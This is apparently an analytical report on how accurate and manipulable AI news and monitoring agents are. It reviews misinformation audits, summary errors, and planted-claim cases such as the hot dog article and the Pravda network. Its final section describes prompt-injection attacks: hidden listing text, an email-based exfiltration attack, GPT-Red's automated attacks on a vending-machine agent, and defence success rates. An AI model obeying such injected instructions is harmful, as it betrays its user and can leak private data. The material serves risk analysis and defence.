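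Critics have also objected to NewsGuard's prompts. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed paper, examined a separate NewsGuard report from March 2025, in which chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin sites in 33% of answers. According to the paper, NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. The paper's own test ran 13 prompts four times each on four chatbots in two countries, and 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim.

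They attributed most of the citations of the pro-Kremlin sites to data voids, subjects on which reliable pages are scarce and poor ones fill the search results. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered. This is a particular problem for information agents because people often set them up to watch narrow subjects, such as one model of car seat, that few news organizations will ever write about.

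In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard replies that real users do ask leading and malicious questions, and that anyone who repeats an audit weeks later will get different answers because fact-checks have since appeared. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this debate, since it sells its data to AI companies and has launched a rival answer service, NewsGuard AI. Its point about timing is still good, and it matters more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent that reports news immediately reads the web before most fact-checks exist.

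NewsGuard's prompts are less similar to the instructions a monitoring agent gets. The parent's instruction doesn't mention a false claim or ask the agent to spread one. Some users will write leading instructions, such as "alert me when there is more proof that the vaccine was withdrawn", but NewsGuard's combined rate doesn't show how an agent would respond to those alone.

### How a screenshot became news

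During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, X users claimed that a Chinese military cargo plane had switched off its transponder, the device that broadcasts an aircraft's position, and secretly flown to Iran. Their evidence was a screenshot from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 showing a plane icon above Iran. The route belonged to Cargolux, a Luxembourg airline in which a Chinese state airline has a minority stake.

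Talbot and Olson, writing for NewsGuard, report that the organization looked up the flight numbers in the screenshots and found that none of the planes had landed in Iran or crossed its airspace. Flightradar24 confirmed this, and Cargolux published a denial on its website. By then, The Telegraph in Britain and News.com.au in Australia had run the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X wrote that "multiple credible reports" confirmed the landing.

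An agent told to "keep me updated on Chinese support for Iran" would at first have found only the posts, and a cautious agent might have ignored them. Once the newspapers published the claim, it would have come from outlets with good reputations, including News.com.au, which NewsGuard itself rated 100 out of 100. Favoring authoritative sites would have made the agent more likely to send the false update. Waiting for a second report wouldn't have helped either, because the later reports repeated the story without independent evidence. The agent would have needed to give the airline's denial or the flight records more weight than the number of articles.

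The available evidence can change quickly. In a later case, from October 2026, a video that was probably altered with AI appeared to show a former student accusing a US Senate candidate of misconduct. AI Overviews, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the allegation when NewsGuard asked about it. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that the tools cited professional fact-checkers when AFP tried again after the claim had been widely debunked. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available at the time of the first query. An information agent may send an update repeating such a claim before it is debunked, while someone who asks a chatbot a day later gets the corrected answer.

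Chatbots don't always pick up corrections. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial with chatbots. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles, while others kept repeating the mistake.

### What retrieval corrects

A strong argument for retrieval is that a model would be much worse at following the news without it. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that web access and a greater willingness to answer made chatbots more accurate on some prompts even as they amplified falsehoods on others.

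A fairer comparison is with what users would find by searching for themselves. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They left a story unchallenged less often than the search results did, even though NPR counted a page of results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood.

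The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links. Some of the stories were seven months old when tested, so fact-checkers had had plenty of time to respond. A system that has to judge a story within minutes may do worse than these results suggest.

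Retrieval also depends on whether someone has published good evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated. Curated evidence helped, but an agent on the open web has to select its own.

A current source also doesn't guarantee a current answer. Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, a test unusually close to what an information agent does. The answers were generally right, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But on 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots also gave an outdated figure for asylum seekers'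 weekly allowance, which had changed in June 2025.

Some answers alternated between right and wrong. For England's most recent major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. An agent that compares each day's answer with the previous one could mistake the change for news and send a false alert.

Outdated answers can be harmful when a deadline is involved. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven AI services, including Google's AI Mode, that the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good ran before the 2026 US elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude and Copilot accounted for three-quarters of the clear errors across all questions, so the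 average may overstate AI Mode's error rate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said that some of its safeguards may not have been active because the researchers used a developer connection for part of the test. The researchers said that a separate check through Claude's ordinary website gave comparable results.

Users can catch some of these errors by opening the links in an update. This works well when the update has misread its source or the source shows an old date, but it helps little when the source itself is wrong. A reader who opened The Telegraph's article about the cargo plane would have found the same false claim, whereas a link to Cargolux's statement would have led to the denial.

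## How often does the summary misstate what the sources say?

Even when an agent finds an accurate page, its language model can summarize it incorrectly. Neither Google nor OpenAI appears to have published an error rate for information agents, scheduled tasks or dots. The closest evidence comes from tests of chatbots and AI Overviews, which answer a question someone has just asked.

Those tests may overstate how often information agents make errors, because a chatbot nearly always answers, even on weak evidence, whereas an agent doesn't have to send an update. But updates mostly concern recent events, and chatbots do badly on those. An agent also sends an update only when it detects a change, and it can mistakenly detect one by misreading a page. Because real changes are rare, even occasional misreadings could cause a large share of the updates, as false alarms did in the earlier example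 with a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Four kinds of error

A false claim contradicts the facts. Suppose Tarrowby issues a notice covering T2 seats made between March and August 2025 and asks owners to keep using them until a new buckle arrives. If the update gives the year as 2024, a parent with a 2025 seat will think it is safe.

A claim is unsupported if it does not appear on the page it links to. The update might say that the defect has injured two children and link to the notice, which mentions no injuries. The claim could still be true, but the parent can't confirm it by opening the link. A claim can also match its source and be false because the source is wrong.

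A summary loses a qualification when it leaves out a limit or a doubt that changes the meaning. "Tarrowby recalls the T2" is accurate, but without the dates it alarms every T2 owner, including those whose seats are fine.

The last error is stating an opinion or a forecast as fact. If a lawyer predicts that Tarrowby will have to recall another model, the update may say that the recall "will be extended". This error matters more in monitoring than in ordinary search, because a forecast stated as fact looks like news and may be the reason the agent sends an update at all.

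### Checking claims against their links

Researchers use two measures to describe how well links support a text. Citation recall is the share of claims that their links support. Citation precision is the share of links that support the claim they are attached to. An update on the car seat might contain five claims:

| Claim in the update | Link | Does the link support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tarrowby has recalled some T2 seats | Maker's notice | Yes |
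| The recall covers seats made between March and August 2025 | Maker's notice | Yes |
| The buckle can open under strain | Regulator's notice | Yes |
| Owners should stop using the seat immediately | Maker's notice | No |
| Replacement buckles are free | None | No link to check |

Links support three of the five claims, so citation recall is 60%. Three of the four links support their claims, so citation precision is 75%. Deleting the link after "stop using the seat immediately" would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. It would also make the update worse, because the parent would lose the link that exposes the mistake.

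Neither measure reflects whether a claim is true or how much it matters, so the wrong instruction about using the seat counts as much as the missing link for the free buckles.

### When journalists graded the answers

An early test measured only whether AI search tools could identify a source. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight tools passages from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong. The result is now mostly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models and people who monitor a topic rarely need to trace a quotation.

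A later study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came closer to ordinary use. It was run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them and an issue of some kind in 81%.

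| Problem | Answers with a significant issue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | ChatGPT gave many figures on China's exports that neither of its sources contained |
| Accuracy | 20% | ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope five weeks after his death |
| Missing context | 14% | ChatGPT reported that climate change had worsened 25 of 219 disasters, when researchers had investigated only 29 of them |
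| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | Copilot repeated the White House's explanation of its tariffs as if nobody disputed it |

The 45% figure is a poor estimate for information agents, partly because Gemini raised it so much. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three chatbots, and most of the gap came from sourcing. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it.

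The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini claimed to follow it without doing so. Few people would include that in a standing instruction, so the accuracy results are a better guide to monitoring agents. All four chatbots had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers.

Other parts of the test's design probably made the results better than they would be for monitoring. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks during the test. The organizers also had to choose the questions well in advance, so few were about stories that were still developing. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

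The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that chatbots often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. An information agent could easily make the same mistake, because it keeps retrieving old and new reports on one subject.

In another case from the study, Perplexity found nothing on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The same error would be serious in an agent that found no recall notice, because it could tell the parent that there is no recall. "I found no recall notice on the regulator's site" would be accurate, and would also tell the parent where the agent had looked.

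The chatbots may have improved since December 2024, when the BBC collected answers for an earlier study. The share of BBC-rated answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The two rounds used somewhat different methods and versions of the chatbots, so the comparison is rough.

The study did not have journalists rate summaries written by people, so it can't show how much worse the chatbots were than people. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, because they were pressing regulators to enforce the law on information integrity (EBU, 2025). The EBU was also looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

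### How accurate are Google's AI Overviews?

AI Overviews are more similar to Google's information agents, since both are part of Search. Google says Overviews generally don't make things up the way other AI systems do, because they draw on retrieved pages. Two studies tested this claim in 2026, but neither covered AI Mode, where the agents run.

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald, describes a test the Times commissioned from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi tested 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Google's AI Overviews answered 85% correctly in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But over the same period, the share of correct answers with links that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

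Some of the errors came from poor sources. An Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, when it opened in 1986, and one of its three links was a Wikipedia page that gave both years. Others came from misreading a good source. Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's own list of members, which includes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, but the Overview said there was no record of his induction. In a case outside the test, a man searched for the date of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, and the Overview said there were no credible reports that he had died, although a newspaper headline about his death appeared just below it.

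Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by at most about three percentage points between SimpleQA and a version that Google corrected. That largely answers the complaint about wrong answers, but not the one about unrealistic questions. Oumi also graded the Overviews with AI models and checked only a small sample by hand. It sells tools for building models like the one it used.

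Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used more realistic searches in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, the audit of 55,393 queries mentioned earlier. They took the queries from Google's lists of trending searches in March and April 2026. They split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the pages that the Overview cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported: 7.0% did not appear on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. Only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim.

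Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and overturned two, both for being too lenient. The 11% figure may still be too high, because Xu and colleagues did not collect the text of social media posts and videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers copied them. Overviews about the weather, for example, used live data that a newer forecast had since replaced. A person who opens an update hours after it arrives could also find that the source has changed, and mistake a correct update for a wrong one.

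Oumi reported a much higher rate, with 33% of claims unsupported. Its questions were harder, and it also applied a stricter test, comparing each Overview only with the passages that the links pointed to. Xu and colleagues used the full text of every cited page. Oumi's test better reflects what a parent sees after tapping a link and reading only the highlighted passage, while the more lenient test better measures how often the model adds something that none of its cited pages contains.

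Better sources may not reduce these misstatements. Xu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the quality of the cited sites and the share of supported claims (a correlation of about 0.045, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). An agent that prefers the regulator's notice to a parenting blog starts from better information but may be just as likely to misstate it.

### Apple's false headlines

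Apple's notification summaries are the best-known case of AI summaries that users receive without requesting each one. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, shortened iPhone notifications and combined several from the same app into one. In December 2024, it produced a notification under the BBC's name that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive, had not shot himself.

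According to 9to5Mac, the feature appeared to have combined three BBC alerts, separated by semicolons. The other two alerts were about a Syrian mother and a police raid in South Korea. T3 traces the false summary to a headline that began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court". The semicolons kept the stories apart, so the error probably came from shortening that headline rather than from mixing it with another story.

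Combining three headlines in one notification meant they had to be shortened more. Apple's model cut a headline of more than 15 words to four. It kept the name and the idea of a shooting but dropped "CEO" and "suspect", which showed who had been shot and why Mangione was in the news. The model then had to supply a new verb and object, and it got them wrong.

Willison (2024) notes that a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court was also shortened to "Netanyahu arrested". The summary left out the word "warrant" and so reported an arrest that had not happened. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story Claimed Luigi Mangione* lists two more false alerts. One named Luke Littler as the winner of the world darts final before he had played it, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

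Willison understood that the summaries came from a model small enough to run on a phone, with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A larger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But any model that fits several stories into one line must leave something out, and qualifications are easy to cut. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot gave the shortest answers and most often had significant issues with context, in 23% of answers compared with about 10% for the others.

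The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged Apple to disable its AI notification summaries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries* (2024). Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were summaries. Two weeks later, it released a test version of its iPhone software that turned summaries off for news and entertainment apps, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 18.3 temporarily disables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for select apps, more* (2025).

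For other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics, warned users that they might contain errors, and let people turn them off for a single app from the lock screen (MacRumors, *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News*, 2025). Apple restored summaries for news later in 2025 with iOS 26, let users choose whether to turn them on, and warned that a summary might change the meaning of a headline. These warnings remind people to be careful but don't help them identify which summaries are wrong.

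Apple's users could tap a summary to see the original alerts, but someone who gets an update from an information agent has to open a web page and find the relevant passage. If a notification about the car seat has room for only one line, "Some T2 seats recalled: check date on label" would be safer than "Tarrowby recalls T2", because the parent would know to check the details.

### How small error rates add up

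An agent that is usually right will still send some wrong updates if it runs for long enough. If each update has a 5% chance of containing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 updates is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. For an error rate p and n updates, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The rates below are only illustrations, since no measured rate for information agents is available.

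| Error rate per update | Chance of an error in 10 updates | In 20 updates | In 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | More than 99.9% |

A person who gets one update a day would probably receive a wrong one within two weeks at the 5% rate, and within ten weeks at the 1% rate. Checking every update would catch many errors, but it would use up most of the time the agent saves. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that a single answer could take several hours to check fully. A short update with one good link would take far less time.

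Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The Overviews that Xu and colleagues examined had about 13 claims each on average, and 11% of all claims were unsupported. If every claim had the same independent chance of being unsupported, an Overview of that length would have about a 22% chance of being fully supported. In fact, 41.9% of the Overviews were fully supported. Differences in length explain part of the gap, but errors probably also concentrate in certain Overviews.

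The rate of unsupported claims also seems to vary by topic. About 5% of health claims were unsupported, compared with 14% of shopping claims, even after the researchers removed searches that depended on live information. The shopping figure is weak evidence because it comes from at most 23 Overviews, but shopping is one of the main uses Google suggests for its agents.

When errors cluster on one topic, they reach fewer users, but each of those users gets more of them. Suppose 1,000 users each get 20 updates, with an average error rate of 5%. If the errors are independent, about 640 users get at least one wrong update. But if 100 of the users follow a topic on which the agent gets half of its updates wrong, and it makes no mistakes for the other 900, the average is still 5%, while those 100 users get about ten wrong updates each. The other 900 would have no reason, from their own updates,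 to warn a friend who follows the difficult topic.

A particular user could therefore learn very little from a published average, and a useful test would have to report results by topic. Clustering also limits what users can learn from checking updates themselves. A parent who finds ten restaurant updates correct has learned little about how the agent handles recalls. A second update on the same subject does not necessarily confirm the first, either. If the agent confuses the Tarrowby T2 with a similar model, the T20, it may well repeat the mistake the following week, and the parent will have two wrong updates that agree.

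## Can outsiders plant false claims or hidden instructions?

Most of the errors described so far are accidental, but outsiders can also cause them on purpose in two main ways. The first is a planted claim, a false or self-serving statement that someone publishes so that AI systems will find and repeat it. The second is prompt injection, text in outside content that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction.

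A planted claim is false information that the agent may repeat, while an injection is text that the agent follows as an instruction. Suppose a competitor of Tarrowby publishes a page falsely claiming that the T2's buckle failed a safety test. An agent that sends this to the parent as news is still doing what the parent asked, but with false information. If the page instead contains text that gets the agent to recommend the competitor's seat, or to leave a real recall out of the update, the agent is no longer carrying out the parent's instruction. Protection against one problem doesn't necessarily help with the other, since an agent that never follows instructions from web pages could still repeat a false claim from one.

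### A made-up hot dog contest

In February 2026, the BBC published a test by Thomas Germain, one of its technology journalists. In Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain said he had been tipped off that influencing AI answers could be as easy as publishing a post on your own website, and that people were apparently doing it all over the internet. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal site that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship in South Dakota.

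ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated a false claim that Germain was very good at eating hot dogs. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes him as writing, "Every word is a lie". The claim appeared in Google's AI answers within 24 hours, according to eWeek's *Google's AI Search Crackdown Puts Australian Businesses and Regulators on Notice* (2026). That article also lists AI Mode, which hosts Google's information agents, among the features that planted pages can influence.

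Germain picked an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data on searches for it was a flat line, so he had almost no competition. A new page on a subject covered by 500 others has to outrank nearly all of them to be among the few that the model reads, and the model will probably also read pages that disagree. If only three other pages exist, the model may well read them all, and the new page makes up a quarter of its evidence. The other three may not mention the claim at all, and then nothing the model reads contradicts it.

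Monitoring probably makes such subjects even easier to influence, because the agent is looking for changes. If nobody has written about the Tarrowby T2 for months, a planted page about it is the only new item the agent finds, and so the one most likely to trigger an update.

The test shows that one page can be enough to plant a false claim, but not how often this happens or whether it would work on a subject people care about. A false claim about a popular car would compete with thousands of other pages, while one about a single model of child seat would compete with far fewer, and more people have a reason to make it.

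On 15 May 2026, Google changed the wording of its spam policies, the rules websites must follow to appear in its search results, to define spam as including "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". eWeek calls the BBC's investigation the trigger, whereas Google said it wanted to make clear that the policies cover all of Search. The update introduced no new rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), and Google described it as a clarification of rules it already enforced (eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*). Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that a site that uses spam tactics to get into AI answers risks action from Google.

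These rules work best against sites with a visible pattern, such as thousands of copied pages. Germain's article was a single page on a real person's website, and Google would have had to check whether the contest took place to recognize the article as false. Enforcement also tends to come late for a monitoring agent, which may send its update the day the page appears.

Shortly before Germain's test, OpenAI wrote in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that its link checks for web browsing protect private data but do not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

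### The dispute over the Pravda network

Germain planted one page, whereas the Pravda network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 across about 150 sites, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The network, which has no connection with the Russian newspaper Pravda, only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers (Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025)). Few people seem to read it. The Decoder cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

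Publishing so many articles for so few readers would make sense if the intended audience were AI systems. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project proposed this explanation in February 2025 and called it "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). Their article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, describes this motive only as a "potential intent".

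Grooming could work in two ways. Developers might train a model on text that includes the network's articles, which would take months to have any effect and would then be hard to reverse. Or a chatbot might find the articles when it searches the web, which could happen within a day. Accounts of the network often mix the two. NewsGuard emphasized the second in its report, accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Retrieval is also the main concern for information agents, because they are meant to read newly published material.

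The two tests of the network's influence, mentioned earlier for their criticism of each other's methods, differed in several ways:

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | Ten, including smaller services such as You.com and Pi | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok |
| Subjects | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 prompts: five from NewsGuard, three on widely debunked claims, five on very narrow claims |
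| Answers that repeated a false claim | 33% | 5% |

Ten of the academic team's 13 prompts concerned narrow claims, so the prompts were not uniformly easier. However, the team counted more strictly, labelling an answer as supporting disinformation only if it confirmed the claim. It also ran its test some weeks after NewsGuard's report had attracted wide coverage, so the chatbots may have had better pages to find. In an informal retest described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false stories and linked to fact-checkers.

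The chatbots also differed widely from the 5% average. Gemini supported the false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out at 14 of the 21 failures. Copilot produced almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, so it must have cited them in close to a third of its 104 answers. Only four of the 34 used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified it as a source of disinformation.

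Fourteen of the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's prompts and 20 from the team's own narrow prompts, about matters such as biological laboratories in Armenia. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* treats this as evidence against grooming, because successful grooming should have affected broad questions too. It attributes the citations to the data voids described earlier and concludes that users are unlikely to see such content under normal conditions, because they would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would have to fail.

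That argument is convincing for ordinary chatbot use, and 5% is probably the better estimate of how often a mainstream chatbot would have confirmed one of these claims. The argument is less reassuring for information agents, which often watch narrow subjects and ask about them repeatedly.

Grooming and data voids are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Lawfare treats them as separate causes, but Germain's page worked because he deliberately filled a void, and the academic paper acknowledges that someone may create a void artificially. Whether Moscow intended to reach chatbots matters for foreign policy, but a false update misleads the user either way.

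The paper suggests that search engines should show a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass that warning to the language models that use their results. An agent could then label its update "based on a single page". Publishing better pages would also help, but only up to a point, since some chatbots kept repeating false claims that Full Fact (2026) had already written about.

### Why a model can obey a web page

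A language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the retrieved pages as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train the model to give the user's instructions priority over anything in a document. But the model can fail to apply this learned priority. Ordinary software can separate instructions from data more strictly. For example, a shop's database can store a customer's message in a field whose contents it never runs as a command.

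An agent also can't simply ignore every instruction it reads. A recall notice may include instructions such as "check the label" and "order a new buckle", which a good update passes on to the parent. The agent has to distinguish these instructions, which are for the parent to consider, from sentences addressed to AI systems, and an attacker can make the two hard to tell apart.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes an attack on a task similar to monitoring. A user asks an AI to find apartments that meet certain criteria, and hidden text in one listing gets the AI to recommend that apartment whether or not it meets them. In a second example, an AI with access to a user's email reads a message from an attacker and sends the attacker the user's bank statements. The first attack requires only a page that the agent will read, while the second also requires the agent to have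 access to private data and a way to send it out.

Injection is harder to deal with in monitoring than in a single chat. The agent may return to the same page every day, which gives an attacker many attempts, and the user usually isn't there to notice odd behavior. OpenAI's Atlas browser has a "Watch Mode" that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user leaves the tab, but a background task can't use a protection like that.

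The agent may also have access to private information. OpenAI says a dot can connect to its owner's email, calendar and files, and can use health and financial information the owner chooses to share. An inbox is nearly as open to outsiders as the web, because anyone who knows the address can write to it, so a dot that reads only connected accounts can still come across an injection. OpenAI does keep such unprompted research read-only. It also plans to give each dot its own email address, which would let people forward messages to it. That address would presumably need protection from strangers.

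### How often attacks succeed

OpenAI tests its models against a set of known injections. One version of the test places them in results from connectors, the links between ChatGPT and other apps. Another covers web search and function-calling, in which the model uses other software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July 2026, gives the share of attacks each model resisted:

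| Model | Connectors | Search and function-calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest) | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (the smallest) | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The improvement is large, but 9% of the attacks still succeeded against Sol in the search test, which is the most relevant to an agent that reads the web. OpenAI used stronger attacks in that test, so the gap between the columns doesn't prove that search is more dangerous than connected apps. A perfect score on the weaker attacks may mean that the connector test has become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate August report on new versions for ordinary ChatGPT, again gave Sol 100% for connectors but no score for the search test.

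OpenAI already knew about these attacks, but a real attacker can invent new ones. To simulate this, OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, while the defenders earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks, so both sides improved together. In a test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers (OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026)). It could defeat nearly every model up to and including GPT-5.5.

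OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. After that, Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the person typing to the model tries to override its rules. An indirect attack arrives in material that the model reads through a tool, such as an email or a web page. Sol failed against an average of 3.77% of those, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Terra failed against 3.32% and Luna against 2.94%.

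The headline figure of 0.05% therefore has little bearing on information agents, whose users have no reason to attack them. The relevant figure for monitoring is the indirect rate, which is about 75 times as high. It measures how often a very strong attacker succeeded in OpenAI's own test environments, so it does not give a real user's chance of suffering a breach. GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, which probably makes the results look better than they would against an unfamiliar attacker.

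Averages per attempt can also make a system seem safer than it is against someone who keeps trying. According to VentureBeat, a safety report from Anthropic showed that persistent attackers got past its models' defences more than half the time. The gap between that figure and 3.77% may be smaller than it looks. If each attempt has a 3.77% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 19 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

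GPT-Red also attacked an AI system that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real system to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had a description of the system and could watch how the simulated version responded, which most outsiders could not do with someone else's agent.

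The GPT-5.6 scores are for models, but a dot also has approvals and other controls around its model. OpenAI says it uses testing to strengthen those controls, and it describes its methods in a separate system card for dots.

### A rough estimate of exposure

The risk to a user depends on how many hostile pages the agent reads and how well it resists them. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant extent, but expected them to put a lot of effort into it. This is one company's impression from a year when few people had agents worth attacking, so the estimate below uses assumed rates.

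Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day, or 36,500 a year. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, the agent reads an average of 3.65 such pages a year. If 1% of attacks succeed, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 3.6%. Among a million such users, about 36,000 would experience a successful attack each year.

The result changes a lot with the assumptions. The middle column below uses Sol's failure rate for indirect attacks, and the last uses its failure rate in the search test.

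| Share of pages that are hostile | 1% of attacks succeed | 3.77% succeed | 9% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6% | 12.9% | 28.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30.6% | 74.7% | 96.3% |

The calculation also treats every page as a new one, although a monitoring agent often rereads the same sites. Suppose it reads the same 100 pages every day. The chance that any of them is hostile is then only about 1%. But if one is, the agent meets the attack 365 times, and at a 1% success rate per visit the attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at some point in the year. The risk for an average user falls from 3.6% to about 1%, while the few users whose sources include a hostile page are almost certain to experience a successful attack. (If the model reacts the same way to the same page each time, rereading adds much less.)

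Attackers also choose their targets, and they have much more to gain from people who are about to buy something than from people who follow a local choir. Users who monitor prices, apartments and investments are therefore probably the most exposed. A success in this estimate means only that the agent did something the attacker wanted, which could be as minor as favoring one listing.

### What the defences leave open

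Training against attacks has produced most of the measured improvement. OpenAI reports that this training did not make GPT-5.6 less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, which matters because a model could score well by doing very little. But training covers the kinds of attack that developers know about. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one kind that worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI puts that attack's success rate against Sol at "below 10%", still far above the average. OpenAI also says it keeps finding new threats as it continues this training.

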